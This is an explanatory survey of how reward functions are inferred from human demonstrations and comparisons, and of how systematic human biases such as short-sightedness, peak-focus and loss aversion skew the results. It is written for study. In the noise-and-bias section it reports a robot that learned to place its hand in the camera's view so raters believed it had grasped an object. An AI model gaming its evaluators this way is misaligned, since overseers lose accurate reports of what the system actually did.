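# Systematic Bias in Human Feedback and the Reward Functions Inferred from It

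## How a reward function is inferred from human choices

Reward inference means working backwards from a person's behaviour or judgements to a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or step a number for how good it is for that person. AI researchers turned to it because people struggle to write down what they want in a form that a machine can pursue, but can often demonstrate or recognise it. The inference needs a human model, an assumed rule for how a person's reward function produces their choices. Under the usual model, people mostly choose what is best for them and otherwise make random errors. But people also make predictable errors, and an inference that treats those errors as random may return a reward function that the person does not have.

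*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The more likely explanation is the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, but an observer who takes the behaviour at face value would infer that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and missing them. An observer who allows only for random mistakes cannot tell whether the student underestimated the time, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias is no safer. An observer who attributes the late nights to a weakness for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys them, and a machine acting on that belief could delete the draft so that the student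 can write it again.

### Rewards, values and policies

A person stands on the second square from the left in a row of five. The leftmost square holds a reward of 1 and the rightmost a reward of 2, and the walk ends when the person reaches either one. Each square is a state, and a step left or right is an action. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

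Later rewards count for less. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, stepping left pays 1 at once. Walking right pays 2 on the third step, after two steps of delay, so from the starting square it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62. The usual symbol for such a number is Q(s, a): the worth of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The value of a state is the Q of its best action, here 1.62. The Bellman equation links each Q to the values one step further on:

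Q(s, a) = reward for the step + γ × average value of the next state

The calculation averages over possible outcomes because moves can fail. In the grids that Shah and colleagues use, every step has some chance of moving the walker at a right angle to the intended direction. The discount factor alone can determine the best choice. With γ = 0.5, the far reward is worth only 0.5 at the start, so the best first step is to the left.

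### Demonstrations and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this calculation. It starts from a demonstration, a record of a person doing the task, and looks for rewards that would explain it. Suppose an observer knows the grid and γ = 0.9, but not the rewards, and sees the person walk right. If the person never errs, the observer can infer only that the far reward is worth at least 1.23 times the near one (1 divided by 0.81).

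The Boltzmann-rational model lets the person err. Better actions become exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. In the row of squares, the person moves right on the first step 65% of the time when β = 1 and 96% of the time when β = 5. When β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option, and as β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the worse one approaches zero.

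A comparison is a person's choice of the better of two options, such as two clips of behaviour. Here the same idea gives the Bradley-Terry rule, a logistic curve in the difference between the rewards of clips A and B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both demonstrations and comparisons as roughly rational choices from a set of options. The set is larger for a demonstration. If a person compares two paths to the same goal and prefers the one around a rug to the one across it, the observer can discard every reward function that makes walking on the rug good, but learns nothing about the goal. Someone who demonstrates the path around the rug could have gone anywhere, including to places short of the goal, so the demonstration also gives information about the goal. In either case, the observer starts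 with a probability for each possible reward function and multiplies it by the chance that a person with that reward function would have made the observed choice.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made learning from clips practical for large neural networks, after earlier work had learned from preferences in much smaller problems. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and said which they preferred, usually within three to five seconds. The researchers trained one network to predict rewards whose Bradley-Terry probabilities matched these choices, and another to act to collect the predicted rewards. The rewards work like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated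 one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function was available. Their formula adds up the rewards in a clip without discounting, so it assumes the rater does not care when in the clip the good part comes. They noted that inferring the rater's discounting would be just as reasonable.

Chatbot developers use the same rule in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward learned from human comparisons or ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the usual three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. People then compare pairs of its replies, and a reward model learns scores that fit their choices. Finally, developers train the language model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Shapira,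 Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that a consistent skew in a reward supplied by raters comes from the raters, whereas a skew in a reward supplied by a proof checker means that somebody specified the check badly.

### One inference, worked through

Suppose people pick clip A over clip B 73% of the time. Solving the Bradley-Terry rule for the reward gap gives ln(0.73 / 0.27) / β, which is about 1 when β = 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters, since adding ten to both would not change how often people pick A. This percentage alone also can't determine both the gap and β, since the same 73% implies a gap of about 0.5 when β = 2.

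Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that many studies leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. Errors in β matter most when it is too high, meaning the observer assumes people choose more reliably than they do. They prove that if a person's choice falls short of the best by d, the model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−βd) under the true reward function. For a shortfall of 1, this limit is 37% at β = 1 and about 1 in 22,000 at β = 10. Such an observer can therefore nearly rule out the true reward function after one mistake. Too low a β mostly makes the observer slower to settle on a reward function.

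Jeon and colleagues derive this formula as the rule that assumes the least about a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some fixed margin of the best. A wider margin gives a lower β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists other justifications, including the idea that finding the best option takes energy, but still calls for richer models of how people reason. Skalse and Abate say in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the true relation between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any model in current use, which makes every such model misspecified to some degree.

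### Noise and bias

More data reduces the error from random slips. If 73 of 100 comparisons favor clip A, the reward gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.5 (a 95% range). With the same share in 10,000 comparisons, the range shrinks to between 0.95 and 1.04. More data doesn't remove the error from assuming the wrong pattern of noise. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however large the reward gap. Under that assumption, a 73% share implies a gap of 1.13 instead of 1, which changes the gap's size but not its sign.

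Averaging many labels does not remove a systematic bias. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, raters would ordinarily pick either of two replies equally often. If a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, and strain moves their choices 15 percentage points towards one reply, the overall share for that reply rises from 50% to 53%, and the reward model learns an advantage of about 0.12 for it. A shift of 3 points would be too small to distinguish from random variation in 100 labels, but in 10,000 independent labels it is six standard errors from zero, so the extra labels only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion. The percentages are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured how far strain shifts the choices of people who rate chatbot replies.

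*ABC-Align* (2026) separates noise from bias in a simulation where the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features. The noisy rater judges each pair by the difference in true reward plus a new random amount each time. The biased rater has no randomness, but its weights are shifted away from the true ones in a fixed direction, so its labels are perfectly consistent with the wrong reward.

Some reward models tolerate a lot of noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained on data in which a quarter of the labels were random scored 0.804 on RewardBench, where chance is 0.5, and stayed competitive with a model trained on clean labels. A systematic shift in the labels also did little damage. One likely reason is that an even shift need not change which reply ranks higher. If so, a consistent error is harmful only if it also favours some options over others.

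Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe systematic suboptimality as departures from the best choice that persist over time instead of occurring independently. In their example, a commuter with three routes to work takes route A four days in a row although route B is better. An observer who knows the commuter's reward function and uses the Boltzmann-rational model will still confidently predict route B for day five, because the model treats each day's mistake as independent. An observer using the same model to learn the reward function will shift towards rewards that make route A better, because four independent mistakes in a row are improbable, and will therefore mistake the commuter's habit for a preference.

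Errors of perception can also bias the inferred reward function. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the 2017 clip experiments, describes a robot whose task was to grasp objects. It learned to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight, which looked like a successful grasp to the raters although the robot had not grasped anything. More raters watching from the same angle would have been fooled too, so the researchers had to change the picture by adding thick white lines as visual cues.

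A good fit to the recorded choices does not reveal these problems. Steinhardt and Evans argue that, in inverse reinforcement learning, accurate predictions of what can be observed are only weak evidence that the hidden quantities have been inferred correctly. Without some assumption about how the person plans, even unlimited data cannot determine what the person wants.

### Checking the answer

To check whether an inference went wrong, an experimenter needs the true reward function, which is unknown for real people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, consider asking people to report their rewards and then trying to predict the reports from behaviour. But biases may distort the reports too, and an experimenter with mistaken ideas about those biases would never discover the mistake. Experimenters also can't recruit people whose only bias is short-sightedness. Most controlled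 studies therefore simulate the person. The experimenter writes down a reward function, computes how someone with a chosen bias would act on it, infers a reward function from that behaviour, and compares the result with the original. A limitation is that the simulated person has only the bias that the experimenter put in.

A halfway option is to give real people a goal. Ghosal and colleagues had seven volunteers pursue assigned reward functions on a coloured grid. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a sentence or two about each task and scored the results on the task's own reward. On the simulated robotics tasks, human answers were mostly 50–100% as efficient as answers computed from that reward. These studies show how people pursue an assigned goal, which may differ from how they pursue their own.

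Two scores recur in the simulations. Normalised regret is the share of achievable true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward. Ghosal and colleagues compute it as

regret = 1 − (R_inferred − R_random) / (R_true − R_random)

where each R is an amount of true reward: what a machine earns by doing its best on the inferred reward function, by moving at random, and by doing its best on the true one. Zero is perfect and 1 is no better than random. In the row of five squares, suppose a faulty inference ranks the near reward above the far one. The machine steps left and earns 1, where the best policy earns 1.62 and a random walk averages about 1.01. Its regret is 1.02, slightly worse than wandering. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses the mirror image, a normalised return on which 1 is optimal and anything above 0.9 counts as near optimal.

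Log loss measures the observer's belief instead of the machine's behaviour. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer assigns to the true reward function, averaged over many simulated people. One set of experiments by Chan and colleagues uses 64 candidate reward functions. An observer who is certain and right scores 0, and one who spreads belief evenly scores ln 64, or about 4.16. An observer who gives the true function a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9, so a confident mistake can score worse than never having watched the person. Log loss can also be high when regret is zero. If the observer infers that the far reward is 20 instead of 2, the log loss may be severe, but the machine still goes to the right and incurs no regret.

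## How short-sightedness and attention to peaks change the inferred reward

Chan and colleagues simulate each bias by changing one part of the calculation that a perfectly rational planner would carry out. Their simulated people can then have the same reward function and differ only in that part, so any difference in what an observer infers comes from the change.

### The Bellman update and its parts

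A planner who doesn't yet know the values of the states can find them by using the Bellman equation as a repeated instruction, the Bellman update:

V_new(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ · V_old(s′))

For each action a in state s, the planner takes every state s′ that could follow, adds the reward for that move to the discounted value of s′, and multiplies the sum by P, the probability of reaching s′. It then adds up these products for each action, and the highest total becomes the new value of s. The planner starts with every value at zero and repeats the update for all states until the values settle.

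Each round extends the planner's lookahead by one step. In the row of five squares, with a reward of 1 at the left end, 2 at the right end and γ = 0.9, the second square from the left needs three rounds to reach its final value. After the first round it is worth 1, because only the left reward is one step away. The second round raises the middle square to 1.8 but leaves the second square at 1. In the third round the second square rises to 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, and its best first step changes from left to right.

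A bias can alter the max, the probabilities, the rewards, the discount, or the way the planner combines present reward with future value. The Boltzmann-rational model also alters the max, replacing it with an average weighted towards the better actions. Unlike this kind of random error, which affects how consistently a person chooses the option that looks best, a systematic bias changes which option looks best.

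### Three forms of myopia

In the simplest model of short-sightedness, a person plans with a discount factor γ below the true one. As γ falls towards zero, the person comes to care only about the immediate reward.

A second kind of person stops after h rounds of the update, which leaves rewards inside the horizon at their normal weight and ignores any beyond it. On the second square, someone with h = 2 stops before the round in which the far reward appears, so they walk left. Chan and colleagues show this effect on an icy five-by-five grid with holes and two reward squares. A person with a horizon of four or less sees only the lower reward and walks to it. A Boltzmann-rational person would take that path only if the lower reward were not much smaller than the upper one, so an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality mistakes a short horizon for a liking for the lower reward.

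The third form is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). The loss of value is steep at first and then flattens out. Chan and colleagues express it as an update:

V_new(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r + V_old(s′)) / (1 + k · V_old(s′))

This version makes larger rewards lose value faster, because a single reward R is worth R/(1 + kRt) after t steps of delay. With k = 1, one step of delay halves a reward of 1 but cuts a reward of 10 to 0.91. Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, describe the original form of the update, which avoids this by dividing the value in the denominator by the reward the person expects. Without that correction, the update also can't produce the preference reversals that hyperbolic discounting is known for. Each step of delay applies the same increasing function to both options' values,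 so the option that is worth more remains so however long the delay. To get reversals, the planner can discount each reward separately by its own delay and add up the results, a method that Zarr and colleagues found generally fitted people's choices better.

### From a hasty choice to a wrong reward

Suppose one option pays 4 now and another pays 10 after five steps. The true γ is 0.95, so waiting is worth 10 × 0.95⁵ = 7.74 and is clearly better. The person acts with γ = 0.7, which makes waiting worth only 10 × 0.7⁵ = 1.68. With β = 1, the probability of taking the early reward is

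1 / (1 + exp(−(4 − 1.68))) ≈ 0.91

An observer sees the person take the early reward 91% of the time. The observer knows that this reward is 4 and that β is 1, but assumes γ = 0.95. A 91% share implies a gap of 2.32 between the two options, so the late reward R must satisfy

4 − 0.95⁵ · R = 2.32

which gives R ≈ 2.2 instead of 10. The fit is perfect, since a person with γ = 0.95 and a late reward of 2.2 would choose in exactly the same way. A machine that acts on this inference takes the 4 and gives up nearly half of the achievable value. Its normalised regret is 2, because the early reward is as far below a coin toss between the two options as the late one is above it. If the observer had known the late reward and not the early one, the error would have gone into the early one, making it look worth 10.1 instead of 4.

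The same algebra works for any delay. The person's choices depend on 0.7ᵗ times the true reward, and the observer reads that product as 0.95ᵗ times the inferred reward. Therefore

inferred reward = true reward × (0.7 / 0.95)ᵗ

Each step of delay removes about 26% of the remaining inferred reward. For other forms of myopia, the factor is the weight the person gives to a reward at a given delay, divided by the weight the observer assumes. The table shows the results for a reward truly worth 10 when the observer assumes γ = 0.95 and knows the immediate rewards.

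| Delay in steps | Person uses γ = 0.7 | Person stops after 10 rounds | Person discounts by 1/(1 + t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 100 | under 0.001 | 0 | 16.7 |

The hyperbolic column ends above 10 because exponential weights eventually fall below hyperbolic ones. Beyond about 88 steps, this person gives the reward more weight than γ = 0.95 would, so the observer overestimates the reward. The person looks far-sighted at these delays, though short-sighted at shorter ones.

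A lower γ shrinks rewards that arrive at the same delay by the same factor, so the observer still ranks them correctly, but it can misrank rewards that arrive at different times. In the example, the person usually takes the early reward of 4 unless the late reward is above 23.8, whereas the true objective favours waiting once the late reward is above 5.2. If the late reward is between those two figures, the observer gets the order wrong and the machine makes the wrong choice. Outside that range, the inferred size is still wrong, but the machine chooses correctly between these two options.

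Delayed costs shrink in the same way. If a treat is worth 4 now but brings a cost of 10 five steps later, its true total is −3.74, but the short-sighted person values it at 2.32 and accepts it 91% of the time. The observer concludes that the cost is only 2.2, and the machine keeps providing the treat.

The same error can affect comparisons of clips. Ghosal and colleagues simulate a short-sighted rater by discounting the rewards within each clip. The usual formula for clips adds up rewards without discounting, so the factor here is 0.7ᵗ, with t counted from zero at the start of the clip. An event that always comes in the sixth step keeps 17% of its value. An event equally likely at any step also loses some value, but no more than other events spread out in the same way. The inferred reward function is therefore wrong mainly about events that tend to come late, such as the consequences of an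 earlier action.

### Plans that people abandon

Someone who plans with γ = 0.7 is impatient but consistent. As time passes, the weights of all future rewards grow by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. With hyperbolic weights, the order can change. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow but would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. With a weight of 1/(1 + d) after d days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today. Thirty days earlier, the $110 is worth $3.44 and the $100 is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger payment but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

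*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) presents a small decision problem built around such a reversal. A person can buy a gym membership, with a reward of −1, or go home, with a reward of 0. A member can then exercise, with a reward of −16, or go home. The benefits of exercise come one step later, with a reward of 30. A reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + t).

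Before the person buys the membership, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. After the purchase, the exercise is immediate and the benefit is one step away, so the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is better. The rewards haven't changed, but the weight on the exercise has risen from 1.5 times to twice the weight on the benefit.

The person's behavior depends on whether they foresee this change of mind. A naive planner assumes that their future self will weigh things as they do today, so they buy the membership intending to exercise, but then go home. A sophisticated planner predicts the change of mind and goes home at once, because buying the membership would only waste the fee. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute planner, who keeps to their initial preferences and therefore buys the membership and exercises. All three would act alike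 under exponential discounting, the only form of discounting that never produces a reversal. A fixed horizon can also produce one when a distant reward comes within it.

In the formulas of Evans and colleagues, naive and sophisticated planners both give a reward d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kd). They differ only in the delay they use to predict what they will do at the next step. Naive planners keep counting the delay from today, so they use d + 1. Sophisticated planners reset the delay to zero, because it will be zero when they make that choice.

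Suppose the naive person in the gym example makes Boltzmann errors with β = 1. In each of the two choices, they value their preferred option 1 higher than the other, so they buy the membership 73% of the time and, once they have it, go home 73% of the time. An observer who assumes γ = 0.95 and no reversals sees that members usually go home and concludes that exercising isn't worthwhile. Since later exercise then can't explain the purchase, the observer infers that buying the membership is rewarding in itself, with a reward of +1 instead of −1. If the observer knows that the benefit is 30, the inferred reward for exercising is −29.5 instead of −16. A machine that maximized these inferred rewards would buy memberships and leave them unused, although with the true rewards and γ = 0.95, buying and exercising is worth 10.9.

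The sophisticated person buys only 27% of the time, so the observer correctly infers that the fee is worth −1. The observer still makes the same mistake about exercise, because this person also tends to go home after buying.

People who plan around their own short-sightedness can also mislead an observer who is inferring their preferences. Evans and colleagues describe two people who both prefer a vegetarian cafe to a donut shop when they consider the choice from a distance. Alice is naive and doesn't foresee that she will be tempted. She takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes a donut shop, and gives in when she gets close to it. Beth is sophisticated and foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to avoid it. Beth reaches the cafe, but an observer who allows only for random error must attribute her detour to a series of mistakes or a liking for long walks. That observer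 would also find Alice's route puzzling, because if she had wanted a donut all along, she could have gone to another branch closer to where she started.

### Judging an experience by its peak

Extremal bias alters the part of the update that adds the present reward to future value. With the formula from Ghosal and colleagues in place of the sum, the update becomes

V_new(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max(r, (1 − α) · r + α · V_old(s′))

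The inner max takes the larger of this step's reward and a mixture of that reward and the value still to come. When α = 0, the mixture is just the present reward, so the person chooses the highest immediate reward. When α = 1, the person keeps the larger of the present reward and the future value, so a path's value is its highest single reward, regardless of its length or other rewards. Values of α in between add some myopia. With α = 0.5, a peak of 10 loses half its value for each unrewarded step before it, so from five steps away it counts for only 0.31.

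Chan and colleagues describe the person with α = 1 as maximising the expected highest reward. This is exact only when outcomes are deterministic, as Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) show in *To the Max* with a small example. The first step always gives a reward of 6. The second step gives either 12 or 0 with equal probability under one policy, and either 9 or 7 under the other. The expected peak is 9 for the first policy, since the person still has the 6 if the gamble fails, and 8 for the second. The update averages the second step's rewards before comparing them with the 6, so it values the first policy at 6 and the second at 8, which reverses their order. Veviurko and colleagues correct this by including the highest reward so far in the calculation. The grids in the bias simulations involve chance, so the extremal people in them undervalue gambles compared with someone who truly maximises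 the expected peak.

Comparisons of finished clips avoid this complication because the outcomes are already known. Suppose clip A has four steps worth 3 each, and clip B has one step worth 10 and three worth 0. A has the higher total reward, 12 to 10. A person who judges by the peak prefers B by 10 − 3 = 7 and, with β = 1, chooses it 99.9% of the time.

An observer who assumes that people add up rewards has to explain a gap of 7 in favour of B. If the observer knows that the peak is worth 10 and the empty steps 0, each steady step x must satisfy

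10 − 4x = 7

so x = 0.75 instead of 3. A machine with this reward function would give up as many as 13 steady steps for one peak, whereas the true limit is 3. If the observer instead knows that steady steps are worth 3, the error moves to the peak, which now seems to be worth 19.

The person gives a run of n equal steps the same credit as a single step, and the observer divides that credit among all n, so the inferred reward per step is n times too small. If a clip has 30 steps worth 3 each, the observer infers that each is worth 0.1. This error grows with how long the reward lasts, whereas the error from a low γ grows with the delay before the reward. Longer clips therefore make this error worse, even though they show the rater more behavior.

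The inferred reward for a bad moment can even have the wrong sign. Suppose one clip has a step worth 5 and a step worth −10, and another has two steps worth 4 each. A person who judges clips by their peaks prefers the first by 1, although its total is −5 and the second's is 8. If an observer assumes the person compares totals and already knows the values of the other steps, they solve 5 + x − 8 = 1 and infer that the harmful step is worth +4.

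*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) states the usual method's assumption that a rater assesses each step independently and then adds up the results accurately, with equal weights. The researchers doubted this because of the peak-end rule, a finding in psychology that people give extra weight to the most intense moments, good or bad, and to the later ones. They played their clips in an endless loop with no time limit, hoping to reduce the effect. The extremal update is narrower than the peak-end rule because it leaves out the ending and the worst moment.

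*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) models people who watch a robot and step in when it goes wrong. Under one of its two hypotheses, the person's opinion of the robot's behaviour rises to a local peak and then falls until they intervene. The algorithm alternates between estimating when the peak occurred and fitting values to the preferences that this timing implies. This assumption differs from extremal bias because the algorithm uses the peak to infer which moments the person liked better, not as a replacement for the total.

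### Mistaken odds and fear of loss

Other biases in the family of Chan and colleagues alter the probabilities or the rewards.

| Bias | Part altered | Typical behaviour | Error in the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Probabilities: better outcomes seem likelier | Risks falling into a hole to reach a larger reward | Hazards look too mild, or risky rewards too large |
| Illusion of control | Probabilities: the likeliest outcome seems nearly certain | Walks beside a hole as if moves never slipped | Hazards look too mild |
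| Loss aversion | Rewards: losses count for more than equal gains | Turns down favourable gambles | Losses look too large compared with gains |

The illusion of control raises each probability to a power n and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. On the icy grid, a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. With n = 3, the person believes that the chance of slipping to a given side is only 0.2%. If falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10, the person expects to lose only about 0.02 per step when walking past one. An observer who knows that the real chance is 10%, and assumes the person knows it too, can explain this behavior only if the penalty is about 0.2.

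To model loss aversion, Chan and colleagues replace a gain r with log(1 + r) and a loss of the same size with −c · log(1 + r). With c = 2, an even chance of winning 10 or losing 5 feels like −0.59, although it is worth 2.5 on average. An observer who knows the size of the gain would infer from the person's reluctance that the loss is 11.2 instead of 5. The logarithm also compresses large amounts, so a gain of 100 feels only about twice as good as a gain of 10.

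Misjudged odds affect demonstrations because the person has to predict what their actions will lead to. Ghosal and colleagues point out that they shouldn't affect comparisons of finished clips, because there is nothing left to predict. An observer who suspects optimism can therefore ask for comparisons instead. Comparisons don't help with myopia, extremal bias or loss aversion, which can change how a person values a known sequence of events.

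### Why adjusting β does not restore the order

An observer who doesn't know which bias a person has might try to allow for it by lowering β. Ghosal and colleagues estimate β by giving the person a known reward function to pursue and finding the value that best fits their choices. In their simulations, this often helped with short-sighted and peak-seeking people, but the observer often still did much worse than one with the correct model of the bias.

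The example with rewards of 4 and 10 shows what β can't do. Given the true rewards and γ = 0.95, the Boltzmann-rational model puts the probability of taking the early reward at

1 / (1 + exp(3.74 · β))

The predicted probability of taking the early reward is 2% when β = 1, 41% when β = 0.1 and 50% when β = 0. The person actually takes it 91% of the time, which no value of β can match. If the observer estimated β from this choice alone, the best fit would be β = 0. The observer would then treat the person as choosing at random and learn nothing from them, which is still better than learning something false.

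If the late reward is unknown, β changes its inferred size. The observer solves β · (4 − 0.95⁵ · R) = 2.32, which gives these results:

| Assumed β | Inferred late reward (true value 10) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 4.9 |
| No limit | approaches 5.17 |

If the inferred later reward were 5.17, waiting would be exactly as good as taking the early reward of 4. The inferred reward can be arbitrarily close to 5.17 but always stays below it, so the machine always takes the early reward. In the clip example, the inferred value of a steady step likewise stays below 2.5, the value at which four steady steps would equal the peak.

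β multiplies the gap in reward between two options, so a positive β can change the size of the gap but not its sign. If a person chooses the worse option more than half the time, an observer who assumes any positive β will rank that option higher.

The same holds for whole policies. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. A wrong β changes the inferred rewards only by rescaling them in this way and by making other changes that don't affect the ranking. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the Boltzmann-rational model guarantees the correct ranking when only its β is wrong, and that it does not guarantee this for any other kind of error. In their earlier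 paper on misspecification, however, Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard human models is robust to a wrong γ, which they found surprising because researchers usually choose γ somewhat arbitrarily.

What can reverse a wrong order is a different β for each judgement. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested this on language models, using questions designed to trigger errors such as anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information. For each question they simulated three labels that favoured the biased answer and one that favoured the sound answer. A second language model estimated D, the probability that a label reflected a bias, and the researchers set

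β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. Starting from a reward gap of zero, each label pulls the gap in its own direction with a force proportional to its β. Three biased labels therefore outweigh one sound label unless the sound one has more than three times their β. If all four labels share the same β, the biased answer wins at any setting.

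The results fit this arithmetic. On the larger of two sets of questions, Horter and colleagues trained models with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, and these gave the sound answer only about 1.7% of the time. A model trained with a separate β for each label gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. The correction depended on the second model's ability to recognise the bias. For the 21 types of bias that it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of sound answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types on which its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one percentage point. The method also needs some labels that favour the sound answer. If every label on a question favoured the biased answer, no set of positive βs would put the sound one first.

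## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a bias from a preference

In the worked examples so far, the observer fixed a human model and solved for the reward. An observer who doesn't know how the person chooses has to infer both the human model and the reward from the same behaviour. Someone who keeps taking 4 now over 10 in five steps may be short-sighted, or may not care much about the later reward. Mindermann and Armstrong prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that, without some assumption about how people choose, behaviour cannot rule out any reward function.

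### Any behaviour fits any reward function

Mindermann and Armstrong call the human model a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. They assume the observer fully knows the environment and the person's policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. This observer can already predict every action, so more watching wouldn't help. The observer still has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

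For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. A planner that outputs the observed policy whatever reward function it is given proves this. It describes a person who acts purely from habit, who could love the later reward, hate it or be indifferent to it.

Several other explanations fit just as perfectly and are just as little use. Mindermann and Armstrong call them degenerate.

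| Planner | Reward function | What a machine with this reward function would do |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the observed policy and ignores the reward | 0 for everything | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Copy the person |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Anything the person would not do |

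The sign reversal in the last row is possible for any planner, including an accurate model of a short-sighted person. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. For example, a perfect minimiser of −R acts the same way as a perfect maximiser of R.

The possible loss is large. Suppose a machine must choose between two options and knows only that one of them is better by an amount g. If it picks the first with probability q, it loses (1 − q) · g on average when the first is better and q · g when the second is, and one of these losses is at least g/2. Mindermann and Armstrong take a general version of this bound from earlier work on corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the machine follows, it loses at least half of the maximum possible loss under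 some reward function. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper, thought this bound too close to the earlier one to count as new and advised emphasising the argument about simplicity.

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, and observing a perfectly rational person in enough different environments resolves most of the remaining ambiguity. But when we don't know how a person plans, observing them in more environments doesn't help, because their planning could depart from rationality in every one.

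An observer who fixes the human model in advance can infer a reward function, but won't be warned if the model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits the Boltzmann-rational model exactly for some reward function. That reward function need not be the person's own, as with the short-sighted person who looked like a patient one.

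### Why simplicity does not settle it

Explaining a person's behaviour by supposing that they want the opposite of what they pursue, and are perfectly bad at getting what they want, is contrived. The natural way to rule out such explanations is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something.

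They first argue that the degenerate explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. Any planner and reward function that fit the policy also provide a way to compute it, by running one on the other:

K(policy) ≤ K(planner, reward function) + c

Here c is the length of a short instruction. In the other direction, a program for the policy needs only a small addition, such as "ignore the reward", to become a degenerate pair:

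K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(policy) + c

So no explanation that fits the behaviour can be more than 2c shorter than a degenerate one. The proof assumes that the programming language can express operations such as finding a maximum or flipping a sign in few symbols. The NeurIPS reviewer asked how small c is, because the number of possible programs doubles with every added bit. If c were 20 bits, about a million times as many programs would fall within c of the minimum as at the minimum, so being among the simplest would mean little.

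The other half of the argument is that the reasonable explanation, the one that matches human judgements about which choices are mistakes, is more complex than the degenerate ones. Mindermann and Armstrong offer this only as a conjecture. In support, they point out that a reasonable explanation must specify the size of every bias in every situation, and account for why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. It must also settle questions on which people disagree. In one study they cite, participants disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some switched sides after hearing an argument for the other view. They also note that thousands of years of thought about human rationality have not produced a simple account of it.

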